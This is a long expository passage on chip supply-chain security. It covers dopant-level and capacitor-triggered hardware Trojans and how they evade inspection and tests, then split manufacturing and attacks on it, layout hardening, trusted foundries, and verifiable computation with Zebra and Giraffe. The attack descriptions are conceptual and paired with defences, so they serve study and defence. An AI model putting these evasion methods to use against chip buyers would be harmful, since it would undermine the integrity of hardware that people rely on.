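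This is encouraging, but entrants skipped the hardest work because they received a flawless layout file instead of thousands of photographs with dust in them. The file also contained the name of every standard cell, and the designers had arranged the circuit to hint at its purpose. The puzzle shows that amateurs with free software can understand a small circuit once they have an exact description of it.

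One entrant, Alejandro Soto Franco, wrote a simulator that reproduced Jane Street's sample output exactly, even though it treated every tie-high cell, which supplies a constant 1, as a 0. This error disabled the rule against touching stars, so the simulator would have accepted invalid grids. Soto Franco noticed only after comparing it with a separate simulator on other inputs. At 40 nm, the cells that Dorschel's team couldn't tell apart were the ones that supply a constant 1 and a constant 0. An inspector who misread one of them could end up with a netlist that passes every available test but lacks one of the chip's checks.

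Outsiders can rarely repeat the published experiments, so it is hard to judge how well the methods work. Only 30 of the 187 publications that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed came with code, images or other material. The team spent at least six hours on each set before giving up, and could reproduce the key results of seven publications, or 4% of the total. The other results could still be correct, since most of those publications had released nothing to test, and the failed attempts were due to missing data or programs.

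Part of the cause is legal, because researchers who photograph a commercial chip often can't publish the pictures without exposing its owner's design. Karadağ and colleagues suggest photographing chips whose designs and cell libraries are already public. The Bochum team could release its pictures, along with reduced layout files, because Moos had designed the four chips. Three years later, those files led to the discovery of the look-alike cells.

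## Which physical changes can escape both images and tests?

A layout file describes the shapes of a chip's cells and wires, and the microscope images discussed so far show the same shapes. Two chips with identical shapes can still behave differently, because behaviour also depends on the thickness of each layer, the purity of the materials and the amount of doping, all of which the foundry controls. Doping adds impurities to silicon to set how it conducts. The layout marks which areas get which type of doping but leaves the dose to the foundry, and ordinary images show neither the type nor the dose.

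### Changing the doping

An inverter contains two transistors. One connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the type of doping in parts of an inverter can fix its output at 1 without moving any wire or outline.

The team applied this idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, which can serve as encryption keys, by encrypting one secret 128-bit value with another. In the altered version, 224 of the 256 bits in those two secret values were constants known to the attacker. The other 32 allow only about 4.3 billion outputs, so an attacker who could try a billion a second could guess a key in at most about four seconds, without needing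 a hidden circuit to leak it.

The encryption scrambles the 32 remaining bits so well that the output passed all the randomness tests in a standard suite from NIST. The generator's self-test wouldn't catch the change either, because the attacker can choose constants that give the expected signature. In a longer version of the paper, Becker and colleagues add that Intel had left scan chains out of the generator so that no one could use them to attack it, which left the self-test as the only manufacturing test.

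A second design never gave a wrong output, so no test of its outputs could find the Trojan. The team altered two gates in part of an encryption circuit built to resist power measurements, making the gates draw extra power for certain data. Someone who knew about the change could recover the key from the power use, while three common attacks worked no better than on the unaltered circuit. All these results came from simulation, and the team didn't manufacture either design.

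*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reported that a scanning electron microscope could distinguish all four combinations of doping in a transistor and the silicon around it. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had thought that identifying the doping across a large chip would be impractical. The 180 nm test chip in the 2014 study didn't contain a Trojan, but it used the same kind of doping change to hide its design from copiers.

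Sugawara and colleagues polished the chip down to its contacts, the points where the wiring meets the transistors. They explain that the microscope's beam knocks electrons out of each contact. If the contact leads to a large conducting region, other electrons quickly replace them and the contact looks bright. A small region can't supply enough electrons, so the contact becomes positively charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks darker. The doping determines the size of the region. Engineers who investigate faulty chips already used this effect.

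The drawback is that telling all four combinations apart takes up to four times the usual magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. The team estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which makes about 1,230 at the higher one. If the same factor applied to the 28 nm chip that took Puschner and colleagues 36 hours, the scan would take 24 days. Dorschel and colleagues also expect that getting uniformly good images of the doping across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. The experiment distinguished types of doping but not doses, so a transistor that was merely weaker than it should be might still pass.

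There is a much cheaper check for the random number generator. The altered version is always on, so test patterns that the attacker couldn't predict would almost certainly produce a wrong signature. Dubrova and colleagues propose making the patterns depend on a key programmed after manufacture, or having a remote system send the chip different patterns for each test.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a general trade-off between evading inspection and evading tests. An attacker who only alters existing gates has little room for a sophisticated trigger, so tests are more likely to expose the Trojan. Adding a trigger usually requires extra hardware that an inspector could see. The paper mentions one partial exception, a doping change that acts only when the supply voltage fluctuates, but the attacker then needs access to the chip's power supply.

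### A trigger made from a capacitor

In A2, Yang and colleagues tried to make that extra hardware as small as possible. The trigger is a capacitor, which stores electric charge. It gains a little charge each time a particular wire switches and slowly leaks it away. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but one written for the purpose can fill it. The circuit then changes the bit that decides whether a program has full control of the processor.

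The team built the attack into a simple 65 nm processor. It worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary programs never set it off. The trigger took up about as much space as one or two standard cells, compared with 91 cells for a digital version. They estimated that it drew at most half a microwatt, while measurements of the whole processor's power varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction. It slowed one signal by about 1.2 trillionths of a second, which they considered nearly impossible to measure in practice.

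Yang and colleagues argue that images wouldn't help much either, because the added cell looks like any other gate. Someone scanning photographs for anything odd could miss it, but a cell-by-cell comparison with the layout would probably find it, because A2 occupies space that should be empty. If a design house had added the cell to the layout file, a comparison with the netlist should reveal the extra transistors.

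Jain and colleagues nevertheless list analogue Trojans among those that still lack an efficient and accurate detection method. Three proposals avoid opening the chip:

- **Watching the wires.** Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, added a small circuit that counts how often a chosen wire switches and raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold. On a 130 nm chip, it caught an A2-style Trojan.
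- **Tracing the charge.** Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Capacitors Attack*, search a transistor-level design for places where accumulated charge could change a register. Their tool found every Trojan they had planted in a small microcontroller, in 5.8 seconds and without false alarms.
- **Forcing the trigger.** *Guaranteed Activation of Capacitive Trojan Triggers During Post Production Test* proposes pulsing the supply voltage so that the capacitor charges during factory tests, whatever the attacker's conditions. The evidence is from simulation.

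The first result is weaker than it looks because it depends on the threshold, which Hou and colleagues set at 64 switches within 256 clock cycles. Their Trojan needed 180 switches, so even an equal split between two counting periods would put 90 in each, above the threshold. But Yang and colleagues' original needed only about 7 to 14 under normal conditions, so the monitor would have missed it at that setting. To be sure of catching a run of seven, the threshold would have to be four or lower. Hou and colleagues made the threshold adjustable and argue that a processor can tolerate false alarms, since it can quickly check whether any program has gained privileges it shouldn't have. The foundry could also tamper with the monitor, as it could with any sensor on the chip.

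Guo and colleagues' method examines a design, so it can't find anything the foundry added later unless someone first recovers the circuit from the chip.

### Why a proof about gates misses these changes

An equivalence checker represents an inverter by the Boolean formula *output* = NOT *input*. The correct formula for the inverter with altered doping is *output* = 1. The netlist still lists an ordinary inverter, so the proof succeeds. It is valid for the netlist, but it assumes the ordinary inverter formula, which is false for the chip.

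With A2, the formula would also need terms that Boolean logic doesn't have, because the trigger's state depends on how often a wire has switched in the last few microseconds, and on the temperature and supply voltage. Even the altered encryption circuit, whose gates all compute the right values, leaks its key through a quantity that the formula omits.

Engineers can use a more detailed model, such as a circuit simulator, which calculates voltages and currents. Yang and colleagues found it impractical to simulate a whole processor this way for thousands of clock cycles, which is partly why they built a physical one. The simulator predicted the number of switches needed to activate the trigger to within about two. For one version of the trigger, though, it overestimated the time the trigger would stay active by a factor of four. A more detailed model can let a proof cover more attacks, as Guo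 and colleagues' model does for stored charge, but someone still has to decide which physical effects to include.

Physical effects can also corrupt data in chips that nobody has tampered with. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often that electrical coupling between the wires changes bits in a neighbouring row. A proof that the memory's logic is correct would not rule this out.

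### Chips that wear out early

Transistors deteriorate with use, and a foundry could make them deteriorate faster. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Shiyanovskii and others to shorten a chip's life by changing the doping concentration. Dubrova and colleagues list thinner wires and exposure to radiation as other ways to make a chip less reliable.

A chip like this can pass every functional test when it is new, because its logic is still correct. It would also pass the layout comparison, since no cell has moved or changed type. Yang and colleagues write that a defender would have to take many chips apart to work out how the foundry had made them. They also note that Shiyanovskii's team didn't build such a Trojan, so no experiment shows how well a check would detect one.

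Buyers could defend themselves by running independent ageing tests. Manufacturers already run samples hot and at a raised voltage to estimate how long a chip will last. These tests should reveal a large reduction in lifetime, but a small one might look like the result of a poor batch. Intent would be hard to prove, since many of Google's faulty processors had also passed their tests when new, with no suggestion of sabotage.

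The attack is also of limited use. Becker and colleagues point out that nobody can predict exactly when the chips will fail, and that failure usually causes only a loss of service. An attacker who wanted to steal a key or stop a system on a particular day would need another method.

### Parts outside the inspected silicon

A package can contain several dies, side by side or stacked, along with small components such as capacitors. Even if the main die matches its layout perfectly, the others could still have been altered. For example, an AI accelerator might have eight stacks of memory, each with 12 memory dies on top of a control die. Those 104 dies are in addition to the processor, and each needs its own reference and inspection.

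An added part should be fairly easy to find with a commercial X-ray scanner, because even a very small die is hundreds of micrometres across. The buyer needs a drawing of the package and a complete parts list to compare with the scan. A substitute with the same size and connections as the genuine part is much harder to spot, and the buyer may have to open the part to detect it.

Components next to a chip can also contain a Trojan. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modified 14 sensors of six physical types so that an outside signal, such as ultrasound or a laser, could make them fail or give false readings. The signal worked more than 95% of the time on average, and the sensors otherwise behaved almost normally. An attacker could make the change during design or manufacturing, or after the chips had passed inspection, during board assembly or maintenance. Some versions mainly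 adjust the properties of existing components, so counting the parts might not reveal them.

The water tank's safety proof assumed that the level sensor gave correct readings, so this is another reason to fit a second sensor, ideally of a different type and from another supplier.

### What an unrestricted foundry could do

Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an unrestricted foundry, but the known attacks may still be detectable. A change that affects a chip's behaviour must alter something physical, and some measurement could in principle find it. The table shows the likely check for each change and the access an attacker would need.

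| Change | What should expose it | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Doping type in a few gates | Unpredictable test patterns if outputs are wrong, otherwise images of the contacts | The doping masks or the files behind them |
| Capacitor trigger | Comparing every cell with the layout | The layout or masks, and later a program on the chip |
| Early wear-out | Ageing tests, or measurements of many opened chips | The manufacturing process |
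| Extra part in the package | X-rays and a parts list | Assembly or repair |
| Substituted part in the package | Opening the part | Assembly or repair, and a convincing copy |

Each of these checks detects a particular kind of change. An unrestricted foundry could find out what the inspectors measure and alter something else. It could also send them clean chips and deliver altered ones to the target. To rule out both, the inspectors would have to measure every relevant property of every chip, but the most revealing measurements destroy the chip.

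Dorschel and colleagues consider only swapped cells, partly because one person with access to the files could make the swap, while changes to the process often require more people or noticeable departures from normal practice. But a single insider might be able to change the doping too, since one of Becker and colleagues' altered gates passed the standard check for shapes that a factory can't make reliably. Changing the process for whole wafers is riskier for an attacker, because engineers monitor it closely and other customers' chips may depend on the same equipment.

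The attacker also can't withdraw the evidence. Any altered chip could end up under a better microscope years later.

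## Can production be divided so that no single factory can attack the chip?

A foundry that has the whole layout can find the register that holds the encryption key and an output through which to leak it. Split manufacturing withholds part of the layout. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry with older equipment adds the rest of the wiring on top. The untrusted foundry sees all the gates but only some of the connections between them, and if it can't tell what each gate does, it can't place a Trojan where it would be useful.

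The division suits factories because they build the transistors first and the wiring afterwards. The transistors and the thinnest wires are the hardest parts to make, so they go to the foundry with the best equipment. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities sent to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in about 2006.

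IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, later funded much of the research. According to IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, commercial foundries had come to dominate the production of high-performance chips, and the programme was meant to let American universities and companies use those foundries safely. Its contractors included both of those universities and the defence companies Northrop Grumman and Raytheon.

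Researchers have made working chips with split manufacturing. Perez and Pagliarini report that the published demonstrations had almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5%. But one of these demonstrations, which Garg and Rajendran (2017) cite as proof that the approach is feasible, used a 130 nm process, many generations behind the chips that most need an outside foundry. Perez and Pagliarini also report that split manufacturing was not yet part of the normal supply chain, and that it is hard to find two foundries that have compatible processes and are willing to work together.

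### Where to make the cut

A lower cut hides more of the wiring, but the trusted foundry then has to connect to much finer wires. Its vias must land on the top wires from the first foundry with a margin on each side:

wire width ≥ via width + 2 × margin

If the trusted foundry's smallest via is 100 nm wide and needs a 20 nm margin on each side, the wire below it must be at least 140 nm wide. The narrowest wires on a 45 nm chip are less than half that width, so the designer has to either widen the wires at the cut, which takes up space, or move the cut to a higher layer, where wires are thicker.

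Ready-made blocks also limit where the chip's layers can be split between factories. Perez and Pagliarini note that standard cells typically use two layers of wiring and memories use four or five. A cut any lower would go through the blocks, which would then have to be redesigned.

Garg and Rajendran describe another version that divides the circuit between wafers from different foundries and then joins the wafers, for example by stacking them. In *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013), Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues proposed moving selected wires to a trusted layer of such a stack.

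### How many gates could be the target?

Imeson and colleagues also defined a measure of how well a split hides a gate. A gate is *k*-secure if at least *k* gates in the part the foundry sees could be that gate, and the foundry cannot tell which one is. A single guess then succeeds with probability at most 1/*k*. The definition allows for an attacker who has the complete netlist and lacks only the match between its gates and those on the silicon.

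In an example circuit, two AND gates feed an OR gate, which feeds a third AND gate that unlocks a test mode. The wires to the chip's pins are hidden, and the attacker wants to tamper with the unlocking gate.

| Other wires hidden from the foundry | Gates that could be the unlocking gate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| From the OR gate to the unlocking gate | 1 |
| The same wire and one of the two wires into the OR gate | 2 |
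| All three | 3 |

Hiding only the first wire doesn't conceal the unlocking gate, because the other two AND gates still visibly feed the OR gate and the foundry can identify the third by elimination. If the designer hides all three wires, the AND gates look alike, and the foundry has a one in three chance of guessing the right one. But the foundry can still identify the OR gate, since there is only one. To protect it, the designer would have to add another OR gate or build the same function from other gates.

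A real circuit has far too many combinations of wires to check this way. Imeson and colleagues analysed how hard the problem is for a computer and proposed a method for choosing which wires to hide. In tests on benchmark circuits, they measured how much overhead each increase in security added.

An attacker can respond by altering several candidates. Altering *m* of the *k* gates gives a chance of up to *m*/*k* of hitting the right one, and altering all of them guarantees a hit. For the key leak, the number of extra gates grows more slowly than the number of altered gates because every copy of the payload can share one trigger. If the trigger takes 63 gates and each payload takes four, altering one gate requires 67 extra gates and altering 100 requires 463. The foundry must still fit in nearly seven times as many extra gates, which also gives an inspector more to find. When the trigger fires,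 the payloads on the 99 wrong gates may also disrupt the chip.

The trigger is easier to adapt. An attacker who could find the 64 input wires, but not their order, could choose all ones as the secret value, because it is the same in any order. However, a tester would probably try all ones early.

*k*-security offers no protection against attacks that don't need to target a specific part of the chip. A foundry can make the chip waste power or wear out early without knowing which register holds the key.

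### Guessing the missing wires

The gates in the example have the same connections, but their positions on the chip may reveal which is which. Placement software puts connected gates close together to keep wires short. If one AND gate is beside the OR gate and the other candidates are far away, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is much better than one in three.

Proximity attacks rely on connected parts usually being close together. Rajendran and colleagues demonstrated the first in 2013. *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Li, Knechtel and colleagues, 2020) reports that it worked reasonably well on designs made of separate blocks with few wires between them, but had limited success on large designs without such divisions. A later attack also used the limit on how much electrical load each gate can drive, which rules out some connections.

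Li and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the most likely source for each cut wire. Its inputs are distances, electrical load, wire lengths, estimated delays, and images of the wiring around each cut at three scales. Training requires layouts made in a similar way to the one under attack, which a foundry with many customers would probably have.

The usual score for these attacks is the correct connection rate:

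correct connection rate = gate inputs reconnected to the right source ÷ all disconnected gate inputs

A wire that feeds eight gates can therefore count eight times as much as a wire that feeds one. On a set of small benchmark circuits, the neural network was 1.21 times as accurate as the earlier load-based attack when the foundry saw only the lowest wiring layer, and 1.12 times as accurate when it saw three layers. The network took less than 1% of the earlier attack's running time.

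Results on large commercial designs are less worrying. Li and colleagues describe an attack on industrial layouts in which the foundry saw four layers of wiring. The best version of the attack still left an average of hundreds or thousands of candidates for each missing connection.

Perez and Pagliarini found the same disagreement throughout the literature, with some papers claiming near-perfect recovery and others only marginal success. They point out that protection often increases with circuit size, so a high recovery rate on a few thousand gates is weak evidence about a chip with millions. The overall rate can also overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who must follow ten hidden wires to reach the target, each guessed correctly 80% of the time, would get the whole route right only about 11% of the time. But an attacker whose target is one wire away would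 succeed 80% of the time, even if the rest of the reconstruction were useless.

Perez and Pagliarini argue that split manufacturing loses its purpose if the foundry already has the complete netlist, for instance from someone at the design company. This is a fair objection to an ordinary split but a weaker one to a *k*-secure split, because an attacker who knew the whole netlist of the four-gate circuit would still have to choose among three AND gates. *k*-security is therefore a much better target than a low recovery rate for a buyer who fears that the designer and foundry are working together, provided that the placement doesn't reveal which gate is which.

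Perez and Pagliarini sort the defences into three groups: moving gates so that distance becomes a misleading clue, lifting more wires into the hidden layers, and disguising the layout in other ways. Each defence gives up some of the benefit of using an advanced foundry. Moving connected gates apart, for example, makes wires longer and the chip slower. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, combine splitting a stacked chip with disguising the vertical connections between its layers. *Making Split-fabrication More Secure* goes further by allowing both foundries to be untrusted. It uses an unusual transistor that the wiring can reach from both sides, so the designer can also hide some of the transistors from the first foundry.

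Split manufacturing also complements microscope inspection. The images Puschner and colleagues took from the back of a chip show its cells but not the wiring above them. If a trusted foundry has added the upper wiring, only the lowest few wiring layers remain unchecked.

### Leaving no room for a Trojan

A buyer who has to give one foundry the complete layout can still make the attack harder by filling the empty space that a Trojan would need. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested this defense. Four teams with 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 Trojans designed to leak data, cause faults or waste power. The layouts followed a freely available academic model of a 7 nm process, and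 nobody manufactured them.

The defenders were not allowed to plug gaps with filler cells, because an attacker can delete those without affecting the circuit. Instead they shrank the chip's outline, shifted cells to break up empty areas, added working gates and sent wires on detours through the emptier upper layers. One finished layout was almost 95% full. The organisers classed a gap as exploitable if it had at least 20 free cell positions in a row or cluster. The winning team removed every such gap from a circuit that had started only 53% full.

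The attackers still got a Trojan into that layout. They used the standard software for making late changes to a design, first to remove unnecessary buffers and shrink oversized gates, and then to push existing cells aside. In the most aggressive mode, they could insert every Trojan into every hardened layout, but most of the resulting layouts broke manufacturing or timing rules. A single broken manufacturing rule can keep a layout out of production, so the number of insertions without any violation is the better measure.

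The table gives these clean insertions for the three best teams. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and attacked the same layouts again.

| Hardened by | Clean insertions with the contest methods | Clean insertions with the improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Team B, the winner | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Team C | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Total | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |

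The winner's layouts were the easiest to attack with the new methods. Each attempt took only tens of minutes. The remaining rule violations averaged 7 to 35, depending on the team, few enough that an attacker might fix them by hand. The contest disproved the claim in some earlier research that nobody could insert a Trojan once a layout was full enough.

The attackers had some advantages that a foundry might not. The organisers told them which registers held sensitive data, and the defenders had no chance to respond to the improved methods. The attackers also didn't have to hide their Trojans, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the finished chips might have exposed them. Pushing cells aside is risky if the buyer compares images of the chip with the original layout, because every moved cell is another possible mismatch. Hardening can't stop a determined foundry, but it can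 force the foundry to make changes that are easier to see, so it is more useful when the buyer also inspects the chip.

### Paying for a trusted factory

A single trusted factory could make the whole chip, which would avoid having to split production or hide anything. The United States has tried this for its military chips. According to a National Academies workshop report, the Pentagon and NSA set up an office in 2004 to secure access to trusted production. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, says the programme guarantees access to advanced foundry services for the government's typically small orders. The services include shared production runs and a library of standard design blocks.

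Small orders also make it hard for the government to build its own leading factory. Knechtel and colleagues note that only a few foundries can make the fin-shaped transistors in modern chips, and that each foundry costs billions of dollars. If a trusted factory falls behind, its customers must choose between an older, slower chip and an untrusted supplier. Split manufacturing is meant to avoid that choice.

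Accreditation is also only indirect evidence about any particular chip. Rambus, a chip company that sells security technology, explains that the trusted system sets requirements for people, facilities, computer systems and suppliers. These requirements make tampering less likely, but meeting them doesn't show whether an employee swapped a cell in a particular layout.

This is an argument for relying more on evidence about the chip. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a congressional committee that also saw a practical benefit, because commercial factories could then make military chips in large numbers without classified facilities or staff with security clearances. But the Pentagon told its inspector general that it couldn't plan a move to the new model until somebody had proved it at least as protective as the trusted foundries. This is hard to prove because accreditation doesn't measure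 how much protection those foundries provide.

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines hardware assurance as a level of confidence, supported by evidence, that an adversary hasn't given a device unexpected properties or behaviour. It rates each threat by the access, technology and investment the attack requires, and by what the attacker would gain, which depends on the attack's effect and how precisely the attacker can aim it.

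In a system at the highest of NSA's three assurance levels, a component whose failure would cause only acceptable degradation can drop to the middle level. But a networked component must have at least as high a level as any component that trusts it or is connected to it without a filter. NSA gives the example of a simple part that distributes power, which might seem unimportant, but an attacker who controlled it could cause a catastrophe.

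If split manufacturing keeps a foundry from identifying the right gate, the foundry can only make what NSA calls a blind attack, whose target or outcome is hard to control. That could be a large improvement for an ordinary system. At the highest level, however, NSA advises a full risk analysis to find out which blind attacks matter, so a split alone wouldn't be enough there.

NSA published a guide to the lowest assurance level for application-specific chips (ASICs) alongside its August 2026 threat catalogue. According to Rambus, the guide still requires military programmes to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If any of the work is done outside accredited companies, the programme should add its own checks. In this guidance, evidence about the chip therefore supplements the trusted factory rather than replacing it.

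The guide mainly covers packages with a single die, so it is of limited help for a design split across stacked dies. NSA has published guides to all three levels for FPGAs but only to the lowest for ASICs, so the programmes that a subverted custom chip would harm most do not yet have a guide.

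## Can a chip be used safely without being trusted?

Even if production is divided between foundries, a buyer can't be certain what is inside a chip. For some tasks, the buyer can check the answers instead of the chip, because a correct answer is just as useful if the chip has been tampered with.

Repeating an untrusted chip's task on a trusted chip would check the result, but it would leave the buyer with little need for the untrusted chip. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes a less demanding check, in a system called Zebra. A fast chip from an untrusted foundry computes each result along with a proof that the result is correct, and a slow chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof.

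### Checking a sum without adding it up

Zebra's proofs use the sum-check protocol, which lets a checker confirm the total of a very long sum by asking a few random questions.

For example, if *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* and *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the four values of *g* are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, but none of the numbers here gets that large.

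1. The fast chip reports the total, 4. It also adds up over *y* alone and sends the resulting formula, *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 4*x*.
2. The trusted chip checks that the formula's values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 4. It then picks a random number, say 7, works out that 4*x* is 28 there, and sends the 7 to the fast chip.
3. The fast chip replaces *x* with 7 and sends *g*(7, *y*) = 7 + 14*y*. The trusted chip checks that the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 28.
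4. The trusted chip picks another random number, say 5, and gets 77 from the second formula. It then calculates *g*(7, 5) itself, also gets 77, and accepts the total.

The table compares this with a tampered chip that reports a total of 5.

| | Correct chip | Tampered chip |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | 4 | 5 |
| First formula | 4*x* | 3*x* + 1 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
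| Its value at 7 | 28 | 22 |
| Second formula | 7 + 14*y* | 4 + 14*y* |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 21 = 28 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Its value at 5 | 77 | 74 |
| True value of *g*(7, 5) | 77, accept | 77, reject |

The tampered chip has to send a wrong first formula, because the right one would fail the check against 5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance that the random number lands where the wrong formula gives the right value is at most 1 in 101. Otherwise the error carries over, and the chip has to send another wrong formula in the next round. Over both rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong total is at most 2 in 101, or about 2%.

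With only four values, this takes more work than adding them up. But a polynomial with 20 variables has more than a million values to add, while the checker needs only 20 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

### From a sum to a chip's output

To apply this to a whole computation, Zebra expresses it as a layered circuit of additions and multiplications. Each value in a layer is a sum over the previous layer's values, so the sum-check protocol can reduce a claim about the outputs to a claim about the layer before. Repeating this leads back to the inputs, which the trusted chip already has.

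For a circuit with *d* layers of *G* gates, the chance that the trusted chip accepts a wrong output is less than:

(⌈log₂ |*y*|⌉ + 5*d* log₂ *G*) / *p*

Here |*y*| is the number of output values and *p* is the prime used for the arithmetic. With 20 layers of 16,384 gates each, 16,384 outputs and *p* = 2^61 − 1, the chance is less than one in 10^15.

The bound holds whatever the foundry did to the fast chip, including doping changes that no ordinary image would show. It also holds for Trojans with rare triggers, because Zebra checks every result in actual use and would almost certainly reject the first wrong output.

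### When the proof costs less than the task

Producing a proof takes far more work than the task itself. Wahby and colleagues put the overhead of earlier systems at a factor of at least 100,000. The arrangement can still be worthwhile because chips made with old manufacturing processes are so inefficient. They estimate that one multiplication takes about 1,000 times as much energy on a 350 nm chip as on a 45 nm chip.

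The evaluation of Zebra used simulations and a cost model rather than manufactured chips. It compared a trusted 350 nm chip paired with an untrusted 7 nm chip to a single trusted 350 nm chip doing the whole task. Zebra did better when the two manufacturing processes were more than a decade apart and the task involved tens of thousands of operations. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that some cryptographic algorithms use, Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip at 1,024 points and was two to three times better on larger transforms. On an elliptic-curve operation common in cryptography, it was about twice as good when several hundred of these operations ran in parallel.

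Even in the 1,024-point case, the trusted chip used more than 99% of Zebra's energy, so a more efficient fast chip would hardly reduce the total.

These results apply to a narrow range of tasks. Comparisons, operations on single bits and memory look-ups make the circuit much larger, so a typical encryption block, which mostly rearranges bits and bytes, would be a poor candidate. Wahby and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer who trusts a modern processor should probably run the task on that instead.

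Zebra's trusted chip also needs a fresh set of secret values, prepared in advance, for each run. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte hard drive of these values would last about a day, and then somebody would have to deliver another one. The follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), calls this assumption "preposterous". It presents Giraffe, whose trusted chip prepares the values itself. Preparing them takes about as much work as running the task once, so Giraffe runs many copies of the task on different inputs and spreads that work across them.

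With all overheads included, Giraffe breaks even on energy at about 30 copies, and the overall gain is about three to five times. It can also handle more than 500 times as many parallel computations as Zebra on the same chip area. Giraffe does less well on manufacturing cost, and it still needs a large gap between the two processes. It improves the accounting but doesn't make the method much more widely useful.

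Hardware for producing proofs has since attracted interest for other uses, especially blockchains, where many computers need to check the same result. *Need for zkSpeed* (2025), co-written by Siddharth Garg, one of Zebra's designers, describes an accelerator that would produce proofs about 800 times faster than software on an ordinary processor. Sum-check is one of the two main operations it speeds up. But this comparison doesn't show that a buyer would save anything over running the original task on a trusted chip.

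### What a correct output doesn't rule out

A chip can give correct answers and still leak secrets. If the fast chip holds a key, it could transmit the key by radio or through its power use while passing every check. Wahby and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the fast chip has no connection to anything except the trusted chip. Meeting this condition may require separate power supplies and shielding.

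Some tasks also have more than one correct answer. Many digital signature schemes use a random number, for example, and a tampered chip could choose these numbers so that each signature is valid but reveals a few bits of the key. If a task has exactly one correct answer, the chip can't hide information in a correct answer, but it could still leak information by varying how long it takes.

Several of Zebra's trusted chips may share the same secret values, and a tampered fast chip could be designed to reveal some of them to the other fast chips through the pattern of its rejected answers. After a rejection, the operator therefore has to assume that the values the trusted chip has used are exposed.

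No proof can make a chip produce output, so a foundry could still build one that stops working on command. The trusted chip would detect this at once and could trigger a fail-safe, but the owner would need a spare chip to finish the task. The spare should come from a different foundry, because the same command might stop two chips from the same foundry.

### Chips from rival makers

If a buyer needs several chips anyway, they can check each other. The buyer gives the same input to chips from different makers and compares the outputs. With two chips, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which chip is at fault. With three, a voter can take the majority. For output bits *a*, *b* and *c*, the majority is:

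(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*) OR (*b* AND *c*)

Voting takes five two-input gates per bit. If speed doesn't matter, the same five gates can process the bits one at a time, and the buyer could build them from separate parts large enough to examine by eye. Voting works for any deterministic task, including those that Zebra handles badly.

Voting among three chips fails if two tampered chips collude by giving the same wrong answer. They don't need to communicate, because all three chips receive the same input and a secret value in that input can trigger both Trojans at once. Wahby and colleagues consider collusion a distinct possibility because few foundries can make advanced chips. In 2016 they wrote that only four could manufacture at 14 nm or below.

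Voting can fail even if the makers don't conspire. If all three foundries receive the same RTL with the key leak in it, all three chips will leak the key, and the vote won't detect it because their outputs will match. The buyer needs separate designs as well as separate foundries, and preferably separate design tools and bought-in blocks.

Voting also makes it harder to keep a secret. Suppose each of the three chips independently has a 1% chance of being malicious. The chance that at least two are malicious is about 0.03%, so the outputs are much safer than with a single chip. But if every chip holds the key, a single malicious chip could leak it by radio, and the chance of having at least one is about 3%.

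### Keys that no single chip holds

The remedy is to give each chip only part of the private key. If the key is a number *x*, the buyer picks *x*₁ and *x*₂ at random and sets *x*₃ = *x* − *x*₁ − *x*₂, so any two parts reveal nothing about *x*.

The chips can use the key without ever putting it back together. In elliptic-curve cryptography, decrypting a message involves multiplying a point on the curve, *C*, by the private key. Each chip multiplies *C* by its own part, and an ordinary computer adds the results:

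*x*₁*C* + *x*₂*C* + *x*₃*C* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)*C* = *xC*

The computer learns *xC*, which it needs to decrypt this message, but not *x*. The chips can also generate the key together, each picking its own part at random, so the complete key never exists in one place. They have to commit to their choices before revealing anything about them. Otherwise, a malicious chip could wait for the others to reveal information about theirs and then pick a value that gives the attacker control of the total.

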